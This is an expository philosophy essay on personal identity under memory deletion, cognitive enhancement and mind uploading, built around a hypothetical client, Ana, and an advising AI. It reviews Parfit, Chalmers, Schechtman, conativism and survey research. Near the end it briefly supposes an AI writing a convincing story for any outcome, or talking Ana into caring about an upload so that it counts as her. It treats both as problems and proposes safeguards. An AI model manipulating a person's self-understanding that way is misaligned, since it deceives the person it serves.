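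The criterion allows much faster losses than this. Ana could lose half of her links every night, as long as new ones of the right kind replaced them. After ten nights, about five of the original 5,000 would be left, and she would still count as the same person.

Slow change may therefore only hide the loss. Parfit (1973) compares continuity to being someone's relative, which a third cousin is just as much as a sister, and connectedness to being closely related, which has degrees. Going slowly protects continuity but not connectedness if the total change is the same. Ten rounds leave 11 percent whether they take ten years or ten weeks. Parfit considers connectedness the more important of the two, so the AI could truthfully tell Ana that she had survived while saying nothing about most of what she might care about. Ana is also unlikely to notice, because each year she will compare herself with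 the previous year's Ana and find that four-fifths is still there.

One defence of slow change is that ordinary life changes people in a similar way. Parfit says he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier, and few people grieve for the teenager they used to be. Ana might also be glad to lose some connections to her past self if she is becoming the person she always wanted to be. And someone who changes slowly gets to live as each of the people in between and can stop at any of them. These are good reasons to prefer ten years to ten weeks, but they don't reduce the loss. The AI should compare Ana with the woman who made the first request, as well as with who she was a year ago.

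The AI should also ask her which links to protect, because this can matter more than the rate of loss. Suppose it never touches a core of 2,000 links, including her love for her children and the memories she values most, and takes each year's loss of 1,000 from the other 3,000, again at random. She still keeps 80 percent of her links each year, but after ten rounds she has about 41 percent of the original links instead of 11 percent.

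Schneider challenges transhumanism, the movement that wants technology to take people far beyond present human limits, with cases like Ana's, in which a person adds one improvement after another until she is superintelligent. If any step removes a property she cannot exist without, the enhanced person will be someone else. Schneider calls this possibility "the technophile's alluring path to suicide". Transhumanists usually say that a person is a pattern of information, so they need to explain which changes the pattern can survive. Schneider considers limiting enhancement to changes that mimic the brain's natural development, but doubts that this would allow a new sense such as echolocation, or even a memory chip for a law student.

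Schneider's challenge does not show that enhancement kills anyone. Parfit can answer her question about how much change is too much, since on his theory continuity holds as long as the psychological connections from each day to the next meet a threshold. But this answer is so permissive that it reassures only people who already accept his theory, and Schneider is right that someone buying an enhancement would want more.

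Some single changes may be too big even for a permissive test. In his 2009 essay *Changing Emotions*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers what it would take to turn a man into a woman in brain as well as body. He doubts that he would call the woman who woke up "me" if the change happened all at once. Her old memories would come from brain circuits that no longer existed in the same form, and it is unclear how she could recall them without the AI rewriting them too. Spreading the change out does not obviously help, because evolution never produced stable minds for the intermediate stages, so somebody would have to design them. This is also a problem for Ana if "far beyond" her present level means new kinds of motivation and emotion, because a chain of small steps preserves her only if each step leaves a mind that works.

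Enhancement could also increase connectedness. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, point out that technology can help people recover memories they would otherwise have lost, and suggest that even a wearable camera that logs someone's day could strengthen psychological continuity. Whether it does depends on what causes the memory. If a photograph prompts Ana to remember her eighth birthday, she regains a real link. If she only learns from the photograph that there was a cake, and later seems to remember the cake, she is in the same position as the climber. A memory enhancement could give Ana many apparent memories of this second kind, and she would still be happy with it.

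### BioDave and DigiDave

Unlike deleting memories or enhancing a mind, uploading can produce a second person, because the same file can run on two computers. Philosophers call it *branching* when one person has two or more equally good successors.

Chalmers imagines a scanner that uploads a man called Dave and leaves his brain unharmed. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the original body and DigiDave in the computer. Chalmers uses them to set out the pessimist's argument, that people would not survive destructive uploading, though he leans the other way himself:

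1. When the scan leaves the brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the brain is intact, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. Therefore, when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

The case for the first premise is that BioDave would keep Dave's house and friends, and the natural explanation is that BioDave *is* Dave. The case for the second is that DigiDave is exactly the same in both situations, and it is hard to see how destroying a brain in one room could turn a program in another into Dave. Schneider gives a similar argument about an astronaut whose brain is scanned, destroyed and rebuilt on a distant planet. If the astronaut had lived, the person on the planet would clearly have been someone else, and she thinks that whether another creature lives or dies cannot affect who you are.

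The argument implies that Ana's upload would be somebody else, even though no living Ana would remain. Parfit's rule against branching does not help much. If continuity can have any reliable cause, BioDave and DigiDave are both continuous with Dave, so under the rule neither is Dave. Taken literally, the rule means an AI could end Ana's existence by running a copy of her while she slept, even though she would wake up in her own bed and notice nothing.

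### Ways out of the argument

One option is to reject the second premise. According to Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided it is close enough. While BioDave is alive, he is closer to Dave than DigiDave is. Once BioDave is gone, DigiDave becomes the closest continuer. On this theory, Ana would survive the destructive scan, and the theory also gives the intuitive answer when the scan leaves her unharmed.

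A drawback of Nozick's theory is that whether the upload is Ana depends on things that have nothing to do with the upload. Chalmers notes that some people will find this unacceptable. It would also be awkward for an AI examiner, which could study every part of the upload and still have to find out whether a technician had secretly spared the original brain. If Ana's brain is destroyed and two identical uploads start at the same moment, neither is closer to her, and Walker observes that the theory then gives no way to choose between them.

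The other replies reject the first premise, or at least the idea that only one of the two can be a continuation of Dave. The difficulty for these replies is that if BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is Dave, then BioDave is DigiDave. But one is in a body and the other is in a computer, and their experiences will soon differ.

David Lewis avoids this by saying that there were two people all along. On his view, a person is made of stages spread through time, much as a road is made of stretches, and two people can share a stage just as two roads can share a stretch before they divide. As Parfit describes the proposal, each person consists of the shared stage before the division and one of the two stages after it. So BioDave and DigiDave both existed before the scan, thinking the same thoughts with the same brain. They are different people, and neither of them dies.

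Lewis's solution makes the number of people in a room depend on the future. If an AI will later run a thousand copies of Ana, then a thousand people are asking for the scan today. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, also repeats Parfit's objection. Suppose two uploads start and someone soon destroys the second. On Lewis's view, one of the people who shared the earlier stages has died, even though the remaining upload is psychologically continuous with that person as they were before the division. Before the scan, each of the two people could sensibly want someone continuous with them to live on, but neither could single themselves out and want to be the one who does. Lewis conceded this, which meant giving up most of what his theory was meant to protect.

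Walker compares people to works of literature. Peirce distinguished between a *type*, such as the word "the", and its *tokens*, the twenty or so places where it appears on a page. Burning Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* would destroy a token, but the play would survive in every other copy. Walker thinks a person is also a type, so a destructive scan would destroy the token but preserve the type, and a thousand uploads would be a thousand tokens of one person.

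To show that the type is worth more, Walker imagines that you are about to have a severe stroke that will damage your memory and intelligence. Aliens can't prevent it, but they can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, as long as only one of the two bodies survives. Most people he has asked would choose the replica. The example suggests that people care a great deal about the pattern, but they might choose the replica simply because the alternative is so bad, and Walker admits that not everyone will be convinced.

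It is also hard to say what counts as the same type. If the type includes every detail, Ana becomes a new type whenever she learns something. If it is loose enough to survive a year of enhancement, somebody has to decide how loose, which is the problem Schneider raised. Turner and Schneider add that programs are abstract, like equations, and don't exist at any place or time, whereas people do things and experience time passing. Burning a copy of *Hamlet* doesn't hurt the play, but if Ana's upload faces a month of agony, a particular token will feel it.

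Cerullo and Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, defend *branching identity*, the view that one person can continue as several. In Wiley's version, identity can only be traced backwards in time. BioDave, the biological person, and DigiDave, the upload, were both Dave, but it does not follow that they are each other, any more than two sisters must be the same person because they have the same mother. He thinks Dave should ask who will later look back on his life as their own, rather than which of them he will become. Both BioDave and DigiDave will look back on it that way.

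Weir objects that two things with different properties cannot both be identical to one thing. Wiley accepts that his relation breaks the rules of mathematical identity and says that personal identity was never that kind of relation. His position is consistent, but it no longer answers the question about numerical identity. He uses "identity" to name something very close to what Parfit says matters in survival.

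His theory also has a surprising implication for Ana. He says that someone who hates the thought of waking up still in the old body after the upload should choose a destructive scan, because every successor will then remember the procedure as a success. A non-destructive scan might leave a disappointed woman in the scanner, but she would be healthy and have decades to live, and Ana might reasonably prefer that outcome.

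Parfit replies that identity is not what matters. Suppose that one upload of Ana would be as good for her as ordinary survival. If the AI starts a second identical upload, neither has the better claim to be Ana, so neither is. Parfit asks, "how can a double success be a failure?" Ana's relation to the first upload is exactly what it would have been without the second. If that relation contained everything worth caring about when there was one upload, it still does when there are two, and Ana has lost only her identity.

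Parfit draws the same conclusion about a man on Earth who has a replica on Mars and will die of heart failure in a few days. The replica loves the man's wife and will finish his book. Parfit thinks having such a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, though he knows this sounds like little comfort to the dying man.

Of these replies, Parfit's requires the fewest strange claims about how many people there are. Chalmers also thinks it is the best one for someone who hopes to survive uploading. It leaves practical questions open, such as which of two successors gets Ana's flat and whether both are married to her husband. An AI could avoid many of these by never running two successors at once. It can tell Ana that, if Parfit is right, she has less reason to want a promise that the upload will be her, but it can't use his reply to make that promise.

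### Weir's dilemma

Weir argues that this reply undermines the usual case for uploading and radical enhancement. Transhumanists promise people that they will personally escape death and enjoy a far better life. This promise appeals to the ordinary idea of survival, that whether some future person is you is a deep yes-or-no fact beyond any pattern of memories. But when asked how anyone could survive as a computer, transhumanists answer that a person is just such a pattern. If that is true, Weir says, Parfit's arguments show that personal survival does not matter in the way their promise assumes.

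Someone who believes in patterns could try to keep both claims. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagines a person who loves cubes and then learns that cubes are just six-sided solids with square faces. She should keep loving cubes and start loving solids of that kind. Similarly, if survival turns out to be unbranched continuity, we should value unbranched continuity. Weir answers with a person who values amethyst because he believes it magically prevents drunkenness. When he learns that it is ordinary purple quartz, he has good reason to value it less.

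The right comparison depends on why Ana wanted to survive. Learning that survival consists of memories, intentions and affections takes little away if she wanted to finish her book and see her children grow up, but nearly everything if she wanted some deeper fact to hold. Parfit (1982) argues that these continuities have some value on their own, since without memory and intention we could not plan, act or even think.

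Weir's argument has a further weakness. If the pattern view is true, it also applies to ordinary life, so Ana's survival until next Tuesday is no deeper than her survival as an upload would be. She may then care less about both, but that gives her no reason to prefer dying to uploading. Weir could fairly reply that transhumanists would have to stop describing death as an enormous tragedy.

His practical conclusion is harder to reject. People who value continuity should want as much of it as they can get, so they should prefer enhancements that change little about them. People who believe in the deeper fact should be just as cautious, because they cannot tell which changes would destroy it. Either way, Ana has a reason to ask for a smaller improvement than one "far beyond" her present level.

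Weir doubts that a superintelligent AI will, as some transhumanists hope, eventually work out which procedures people survive. On the view that identity is a deep further fact, no amount of information about brains and memories can establish who is who, so more computing power would not help. Ana's AI could correctly count every link between her and the upload, but she could not use that count to find out whether the deeper fact holds.

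## Life story and moral character

Parfit counts psychological links without weighing how much each one matters. Marya Schechtman thinks this is a basic fault in theories like his. In an interview, netn.fi's *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, she says that the events of a life differ in importance, as the events of a story do. Some are turning points, and others prove important only later, such as a stop at a coffee shop where you meet your future partner.

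Schechtman's narrative account answers what she calls the *characterization question*, the question of which beliefs, values and actions make someone the person she is. A confused adolescent who asks "Who am I?" is asking this question, while an amnesiac who says the same words is asking what Schechtman calls the *reidentification question*.

### A story she can tell, and a true one

According to Schechtman, we become persons in the full sense by understanding our lives as continuing stories. We don't have to recite these stories, and most of each one stays in the background. For example, when she wrote her answers for an interview, she already had a sense of herself as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career, with reasons for doing the interview, and this shaped what she wrote.

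She sets two constraints on the story. First, the person must be able to articulate it, at least in part, when asked. If Ana can't explain why she avoids a certain street, the avoidance is less fully her own than a habit she understands. Second, the story must fit reality. Ana has to be right about basic facts, such as where she was born, what work she does and whether she has children, but she may misremember some events or disagree with her sister about what their childhood meant. A man who sincerely believes he remembers commanding the French at Waterloo is not Napoleon, even if he tells the story well.

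An AI could apply these constraints by checking whether the change makes sense as part of Ana's life and whether the story she tells afterwards is true. For the first, it would ask her beforehand what the change is for, and later how the result connects with what she was doing before. For the second, it would compare her account with documents and with what other people remember.

### Ana's missing reason

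Removing the memory of the assault could produce a good answer to the first question but a bad answer to the second. Suppose, as before, that the assault is why Ana changed her job and lost half her friends. A month after the deletion, a colleague asks why she left her old firm. She says she was bored and wanted a shorter commute, and that she and her friends had drifted apart. She believes this explanation, and it makes sense, but it is false.

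Schechtman's view allows for some mistakes, and everyone is wrong about some of their own reasons. Ana still knows where she works and who her children are. But the assault explains much more of her present life than a forgotten holiday would. If she is wrong about it, she is wrong about why she lives as she does, and she may make decisions based on that mistake. For example, she might return to the old firm because she can't remember any reason not to.

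The AI could avoid most of this by leaving Ana a short written account of what happened and why she asked for the deletion. She would then know about the assault as she knows about her birth, without remembering it, and she could tell a true story about her job. By the narrative standard, this is better than complete deletion, and so is weakening the memory with a drug like propranolol. But Ana asked to lose the knowledge as well. The AI would have to tell her that this part of her request conflicts with her condition that she still be herself, at least if being herself includes understanding her life. She could reasonably reply that she would rather have a partly false story than know.

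Somebody also has to decide what the facts are. In *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, Plantikow (2008) objects that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident and ignores the work of interpretation, and that her view wrongly denies full personhood to many people with psychiatric disabilities. If the police closed Ana's assault case and recorded that no crime took place, an AI that trusted the file would count her true story as a delusion. Schechtman allows people to assess the same facts differently, but Ana and the police disagree about what the facts are. The AI should therefore investigate a conflict between Ana and a record, since either could be wrong.

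### Enhancement as Ana's own project

The philosopher David DeGrazia, who co-wrote *Personal Identity Theory*, sees little problem with changes to a life story that people choose for themselves. The chapter describes a talented but untrained athlete who decides to lift weights, eat better and train hard. Success will change how she sees herself, and nobody finds this objectionable. Getting some of her muscle from a genetic treatment instead would raise new questions about safety and fair play, but no new problem about identity. By the same reasoning, a year of cognitive enhancement could be an ordinary part of Ana's life story if it lets her do the mathematics she has long wanted to do.

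The chapter takes one worry about method more seriously. The ethicists Farah Focquaert and Maartje Schermer contrast psychotherapy, in which a patient works through her own ways of thinking, with deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes act on her brain and she is much more passive. The more passive method could change her abruptly, in ways that have little to do with her life so far, and she might not notice the change in her personality. They recommend a very thorough consent process, with counselling during and after treatment. DeGrazia and his co-author think this reduces the risk to a tolerable level.

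That is sensible for a single treatment, but the purpose of a year-long project can change. Ana might start in January because she wants to do mathematics, lose interest by June because the enhancement has changed her tastes, and ask to continue for a new purpose. Before continuing, the AI should tell her that the project no longer serves her original purpose.

A change can also be worth making because it breaks with the past. *Moral Enhancement* discusses a man, Smith, who could rid himself of emotions that interfere with acting well. Smith would not become somebody else, though he might lose some of his most fundamental characteristics. The paper argues that he plausibly has reason to keep them only if they have some positive value. If Ana has always been bitterly jealous of her sister, the jealousy may be central to her story, and she may still be right to want to lose it.

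The narrative test is much less useful for the scan. DeGrazia's chapter treats any kind of narrative identity as presupposing numerical identity. An upload that says "I had two children" meets the reality constraint only if it is Ana. Even if its story matched her records in every detail, the AI would still need to know whether the upload was Ana.

### People without stories, and stories for every outcome

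Galen Strawson argued in his 2004 essay *Against Narrativity* that some people live well without experiencing their lives as stories. He calls them Episodics and counts himself as one. An Episodic knows the facts of his past but has little sense that his present self was there. Strawson also thinks that people tend to revise the facts without realising it when they put their lives into words. If Ana were an Episodic, she might shrug when the AI asked how the enhancement fits into her life, just as she would have before the enhancement.

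Schechtman replies that she never required lives to resemble novels. On her view, a life needs no plot, genre or unifying theme, and its story can remain mostly implicit. Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera (2010) offer another reply, based on Elyn Saks's memoir of living with schizophrenia. They argue that Saks's reflections on her illness cast doubt on whether Strawson's Episodic self is coherent and support the claim that a good life needs some narrative.

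Saks's experience may show that a severe loss of connection between parts of one's life is terrible, but Strawson can agree. He keeps his promises and knows why he is standing in a lecture hall. If that is enough for an implicit story, almost everyone has one, and the test will detect only drastic damage. A test that requires more will fail some healthy people. At best, an AI could compare how Ana talks about her life with how she talked about it before.

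A skilled AI raises a different problem, because it could write a convincing story for any outcome. If Ana comes out of the enhancement warmer, it could say she has finally recovered from the assault. If she comes out cold, it could say she spent years putting other people first and has learned to stop. Schechtman insists that neither Ana nor anyone else can make a story about her true just by telling it. This rules out invented events, but a life contains enough real events to support both stories, and Schechtman accepts that every narrative emphasises some things over others.

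A better safeguard is to settle part of the story in advance. *Stories and Selves* (2024) distinguishes using stories to understand past events from using them as templates for future action. A story written afterwards can fit whatever happened, but if Ana says beforehand that she wants to finish her book and be more patient with her children, the enhancement can fail to meet those goals. The AI that changed her should also not help her explain the result to whoever examines her.

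### What people think is essential

Philosophers disagree about which parts of a life matter most, so it helps to know what other people think. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with American participants, who considered moral traits more essential than memories to a person's identity.

In the first study, 148 people read about Jim, who receives new brain tissue after a car accident. Some read that he thinks and acts as before, and others read that he has lost one ability. They then rated the statement that he is still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral. The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience. So even when Jim had lost his conscience, people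 on average only mildly disagreed that he was still Jim.

The second experiment is the closest to Ana's situation. It asked 209 people to imagine pills that each permanently remove one trait, and to rate the result from 0 percent ("the same person as before") to 100 percent ("completely different now"). Moral traits averaged 60.7 percent, personality 51.8, desires 40.4, memories 39.2 and perception 37.7. The averages hide large differences between individual items:

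| What the pill removes | Average rated change |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 73.6% |
| Ability to recognise loved ones | 69.0% |
| Traumatic memories | 65.5% |
| Empathy for the suffering of others | 64.3% |
| Cherished memories of time with parents | 53.4% |
| Memories of commuting to work | 21.7% |
| Knowing how to ride a bike | 20.4% |

Ana's first request would leave thousands more links than Parfit's test requires, but ordinary people expect it to change her greatly. They rated how much losing traumatic memories would change a person above the average for moral traits, and about three times as high as losing memories of commuting. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memories matter to people mainly because they are connected to our social and moral lives.

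The other three experiments gave similar results. When 318 people imagined a soul moving into a new body, they thought moral traits were the most likely to go with it. Another 118 people chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation, and picked every moral trait more often than any other kind. They chose honesty in 89 percent of the trials that included it, and intelligence in 38 percent. In the last experiment, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much different changes altered the friend's true self. Moral changes averaged 62 percent, compared with 45 for personality and 36 for memory. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, a page in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this work, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and records it as successful.

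These cases were imaginary, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied real illness. They recruited 248 people from online support groups, mostly spouses or partners of patients. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and social restraint, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. Participants rated changes in the patient's traits and symptoms, and answered questions such as whether the patient still seemed like "the same person underneath". On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), the average answers to that question were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases interfered with daily life about equally.

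Strohminger and Nichols then estimated how strongly each kind of change predicted a loss of perceived identity, holding the others constant. Each standard deviation of moral change went with 0.73 standard deviations of perceived identity change. Trouble with language had a small effect, at 0.15, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, however, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28. That could easily be chance in a group of 114, but it is too large to show that memory doesn't matter. The same relatives also rated both the patients' symptoms and their change in identity at one time. A wife who feels that she is living with a stranger may judge her husband's honesty and kindness more harshly for that reason.

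The exact ranking also depends on how researchers ask. *The Aesthetic Self* reports that changes in musical or artistic taste can affect perceived identity in much the same way as moral changes. Each participant in those studies considered only one change, after answering a question about how important that area of life was to them. In the pill experiment, everyone rated all 62 traits on the same page, which encourages ranking. Enjoyment of rock music scored only 29.3 percent in that experiment.

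### Getting better, getting worse

Phineas Gage was a railway foreman who became rude and impulsive after an iron rod went through his skull in 1848. His friends reportedly said he was "no longer Gage". In 2015 Kevin Tobia gave people two versions of a story based on this case, one in which a kind man becomes cruel after the accident and one in which a cruel man becomes kind. The change is equally large in both, but people were more inclined to say the man was no longer the same person when he got worse.

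One explanation is that people think everybody is good deep down, so an improvement seems to reveal the real person. Lee and Feldman (2025) describe a 2014 study by Newman and colleagues in which people saw behaviour that fitted moral values as a better reflection of someone's "true self". Strohminger and Nichols's results are mixed on this point. An old friend who had become cruel scored 70.6 percent, while one who had become generous scored 61.0 percent. But in the pill experiment, removing psychopathy scored higher than removing empathy.

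If Tobia is right, Ana's family will be too quick to accept that she is still the same person after a change for the better. An enhancement that made her much kinder might remove as much of her old character as one that made her cruel, but only the second would make them doubt that she was still Ana. An AI should report the size of a change separately from whether people welcome it.

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued in 2018 that this research measures similarity rather than numerical identity. When people call someone "a different person" after a moral change, they mean it the way Ana's sister did when she complained about the enhancement. If Ana became cruel, her husband would not think she had died. The pill ratings support this objection. People gave one of the highest scores to a pill that cures psychopathy, and surely few of them thought it would kill the patient.

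*The moral self and moral duties* responds to Starmans and Bloom by testing people's judgments about obligations. Participants read about two patients whose minds switch bodies, with one mind losing either its memories or its morality. They then decided which patient should die or, in a second study, spend the rest of his life alone in a care home. Moral character affected these decisions too, and the researchers concluded that people are tracking something like identity. This is better evidence than a rating of how much someone has changed, because a difference in character alone shouldn't decide who you owe something to. But people may simply prefer to protect the patient who still has a conscience.

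The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether Ana would still exist, but much better evidence about what other people would miss. Before the enhancement starts, the AI could use them to warn her that losing some of her kindness would probably trouble her family more than losing many of her memories. It should not assume that she agrees. Strohminger and Nichols point out that losing your memories may matter more to you than to your friends, and they cite early work by Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) suggesting that morality may be less dominant when people judge themselves.

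### Whether other people can keep Ana in existence

Schechtman's later book, *Staying Alive* (2014), this time addresses numerical identity and gives other people a much larger role. She now separates the *moral self*, which needs a life story, from the *basic person*, which doesn't. A newborn has no story of its own and someone with advanced dementia may have lost theirs, but both are basic persons.

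In this later view, to be a person is to live a "person life". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Staying Alive* lists its three parts: a person's physical and mental capacities, her everyday activities and relationships, and the institutions and customs that make these possible. When a baby is born, we register the birth, dress the baby, talk to it and later hold it responsible for what it does. Schechtman calls this giving someone a place in "person-space". Other people's stories about someone count as well as her own, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *Staying Alive* notes that sometimes only other people's stories count.

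Biology, psychology and social life normally support each other, and Schechtman thinks a person continues as long as enough of this combination holds together. Ana would easily survive losing a memory, and she would survive the enhancement if she went on living with her family and working among people who knew her. The upload is harder to judge because it would lack her biology but might keep her psychology and take her place as a mother and friend. If two uploads did this, Schechtman would say that neither continued Ana, because people's concerns would no longer have a single individual to focus on. Schechtman's reviewer thinks this conclusion is too hasty, since we can take an interest in a string quartet as a unit although it has four members, and wants to know what kind of unity a person needs.

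Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, go further and argue that recognition by others partly constitutes an upload's identity. They compare this to being prime minister, which depends on others accepting certain rules and procedures. Their main example is the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists recognised a two-year-old as the reincarnation of the previous Dalai Lama, whose disciples then brought the boy up, taught him the traditions and told him about his earlier life. He came to see himself as the same person, and his society treated him as such. Bamford and Danaher use the case to argue that a community can sustain an identity across two bodies without any technology, though they don't share the belief in reincarnation.

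Bamford and Danaher find something similar in severe amnesia. Scott Bolzan lost his memories, but people who knew him helped him resume his old life. A man known as Benjaman Kyle had no such help and had to build a new identity. They conclude that part of what makes up a person is information held by other people. For Ana, this suggests that if an upload woke up with gaps in its memory, her sister could fill in some of them.

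Bamford and Danaher also list what would make people more willing to accept an upload. It should carry over as much information as possible, look and act like the original person, and start without a long gap. It also helps if the body changes part by part and if nothing about the person changes abruptly. Gradual replacement fits this list well, while a destructive scan fits the last two conditions poorly unless the new body and the first weeks are carefully planned. But Bamford and Danaher offer these conditions as predictions about what people will believe, and say explicitly that they are not defending them as good reasons.

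*Personal Identity Theory* rejects social accounts because recognition is too unstable. In a society that did not count newborns as persons, such an account would imply that no adult had ever been a newborn. It would also imply that if Ana's husband accepted the upload on Monday and a court rejected it on Friday, she survived for four days and then stopped existing, even though the program kept running unchanged.

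Bamford and Danaher can reply that the court would have ended a bundle of rights and roles. They would be right, and this matters because an upload that nobody accepts can't be married to Ana's husband or sign her contracts. Ana may care about that more than about any metaphysical question. But they also say that people who want uploading to succeed could either solve the technical problems or promote the idea to the public. If survival depended only on recognition, an AI could preserve Ana by persuading the public to accept a chatbot trained on her diaries.

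Bamford and Danaher don't fully agree about this. In a footnote, Bamford says there is no objective truth about which identity belongs to which human, only what people believe. Danaher suspects this leaves something out. He thinks a hermit who has spent his whole life alone would have some identity, though a poor one. Bamford replies that the hermit's own idea of himself would be enough.

No one knows how long a family would go on accepting an imperfect upload. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) argues that whether a copy seems to be a given person depends on who is judging, how well they knew the original and how long they have. A stranger might talk to it for five minutes and notice nothing. Brunet found no published study in which people dealt with a copy of someone over weeks or months. There is therefore no evidence yet on what Ana's husband would notice by the spring, or whether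 he would notice a change in her values before a gap in her memories.

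## The person's own word as the criterion

Bamford thought a hermit's own idea of himself would be enough to give him an identity. That suggests a much simpler standard for Ana's AI, which is to ask her. She knows her own mind better than a court or a neighbour does, and it is her survival that is at stake.

A *first-person report* is the changed person's statement about whether she is still the same person or has lost anything. The AI could treat it as evidence or as *constitutive*, meaning that the statement helps to make itself true. "My rib is broken" is evidence, because the speaker can be wrong about her rib. An employee's statement to her manager, "I resign", is constitutive, because she resigns by saying it and no hidden fact about her job could show that she was mistaken.

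If Ana's report that she survived is evidence, it is weak evidence, because an accurate copy of her would say the same thing whether or not she had survived. If the report is what makes it true that she survived, this objection fails, because there is no separate fact for the copy to get wrong.

Few philosophers think the words alone could have this effect. Those who defend a constitutive view say the attitudes behind the words are what count, such as whose pain Ana dreads and whose future she plans for as her own. The AI would then still use her words as evidence, but as evidence of her attitudes, which she is in a better position to know.

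### Attitudes that decide who survives

Mark Johnston defended such a view in his 2010 book *Surviving Death*. In its main example, as the philosopher Alex Byrne retells it in Boston Review, people split into two camps after the invention of teleportation. Transporters are sure they survive it and build a civilisation on Mars, while Luddites are sure it would kill them and stay on Earth. A Transporter who hears that whoever steps out on Mars will win a million dollars hurries into the machine. A Luddite reacts as if the offer were to kill her and give a stranger the money. Johnston found no difference between the camps that could explain how one had made such an enormous mistake, so he concluded that each is right about itself, and that Transporters survive teleportation while Luddites don't.

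On this view, what you can survive depends on whom you identify with. Baker (2015), in *Selfless Persons*, quotes Johnston's definition of identifying with someone as being disposed to treat their expected future interests as default starting points in your own practical reasoning. People can therefore learn to survive things. If Transporters kidnapped a Luddite child and raised her as one of them, she would become able to survive teleportation.

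Johnston also imagines the Hibernators, who sleep all winter and believe that a different person wakes up in the spring. He thinks nothing independent of their attitudes could show that they are mistaken. *Surviving Death (3)* (2010), a blog post on the book, doubts that a society could keep this up. When a Hibernator named Sally wakes, she remembers the experiences of only one earlier person, and she can ride a motorcycle if that person learned to. The Hibernators would need a special word for this relationship, and eventually one of them would exclaim that the earlier Sally had been her all along. That seems likely, but it shows only that attitudes tend to follow memory and skill, and Johnston's claim was about what would be true if they didn't.

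Johnston has since given up the view, and argues in *Surviving Death, Again* (2024) that each of us is an embodied will, a conscious agent who can recognise and pursue what is valuable. On this account, our survival is a further fact beyond any bodily or psychological connections, and Ana's attitude to an upload could not make the upload her.

Others still defend a view of this kind. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller, in *Conativism about Personal Identity*, start from person-phases, which are roughly people as they are at a particular time. Two phases belong to the same person when they meet two conditions:

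1. A suitable relation holds between them, such as physical or psychological continuity.
2. Someone desires that this relation hold, or has some similar attitude towards it.

Philosophers call such attitudes "conative." Braddon-Mitchell and Miller prefer a version in which the attitudes belong to the individual phase, and the most important are anticipating someone's future experiences and regarding someone in the past as one's origin. They treat anticipation as basic, so on their view the upload will be Ana partly because she looks forward to its experiences in that way. Most people would say instead that she should look forward to them only if the upload will be her.

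In one example, Martha organises her concern around psychological continuity and Phyllida around physical continuity, so Martha survives teleportation and Phyllida doesn't. Neither can change this on a whim, because people don't choose their basic desires. Survival also comes in degrees, since a relation can hold more or less strongly and a person can care about it more or less.

A person cannot survive as just anything. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller imagine Freddie, who anticipates being a dustbin. If she knew all the facts about dustbins and consciousness, she would realise that dustbins have no experiences, so she could not anticipate being one. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller count a relation as survival only if a fully informed and ideally rational person could still care about it in this way.

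The best argument for conativism is that disputes like this one never end, even though Martha and Phyllida agree on every fact about the machine, neither believes in souls, and they mean the same thing by "survive". If some deeper fact remained, somebody should be able to say what it consists of. Conativism also explains why survival matters to people. On Parfit's view, identity might not be what Ana cares about, but for a conativist, a relation counts as survival only because she cares about it.

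Respect for autonomy seems to support the same conclusion, but it gives a person authority over the decision without making her right about the outcome. A competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons, and her doctors may not overrule her just because they disagree with her theology. Perhaps an AI likewise shouldn't overrule Phyllida just because it disagrees with her metaphysics. The doctors can respect the refusal without believing in the patient's religion, and an AI could let Ana choose the scan while believing that it will kill her.

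Privileged access to one's own mind has a similar limit. Ana is better placed than anyone else to know whether she dreads the upload's pain as her own, though people sometimes misjudge their feelings. That is a good reason to take her word if survival depends on such feelings, but not if it depends on brain tissue.

Byrne gives the animalist's reply that if we are animals, we die when our bodies do, however much we care about whoever comes next. A weaker view, which Kovacs holds in *Diachronic Self-making*, partly avoids this objection. On this view, no one's attitudes affect when a thing begins or ends, but what Ana thinks about herself helps determine which thing she refers to as "I". If the scan destroys an animal and preserves a pattern, her conception of herself helps settle whether "I" referred to the animal or the pattern.

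Conativism has a more practical problem when the adviser is a persuasive AI. If the upload is Ana only because she cares about it in the right way, an AI could help her survive by talking her into caring. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller themselves imagine Freddie in a philosophy class, where her concern for her future shifts with whichever theory the lecturer defends most eloquently. Requiring full information and ideal reflection would rule out attitudes based on mistakes, but not a basic desire that the AI had encouraged, since Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think basic desires are neither rational nor irrational. An AI using this standard should record what Ana anticipates before advising her.

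### Whom to ask, when, and about what

Ana's attitudes can change, so the rule "ask the person" must specify which Ana to ask. Suppose she cares about psychological continuity and goes through with the scan, but the upload turns out to care only about having the same living body. Before the scan, Ana would have said that the upload would be her, but the upload says that Ana is dead. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that both are right from their own points of view. Neither overrides the other, although an earlier person can choose to defer to a later one. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help an AI that has to tell a court whether Ana survived.

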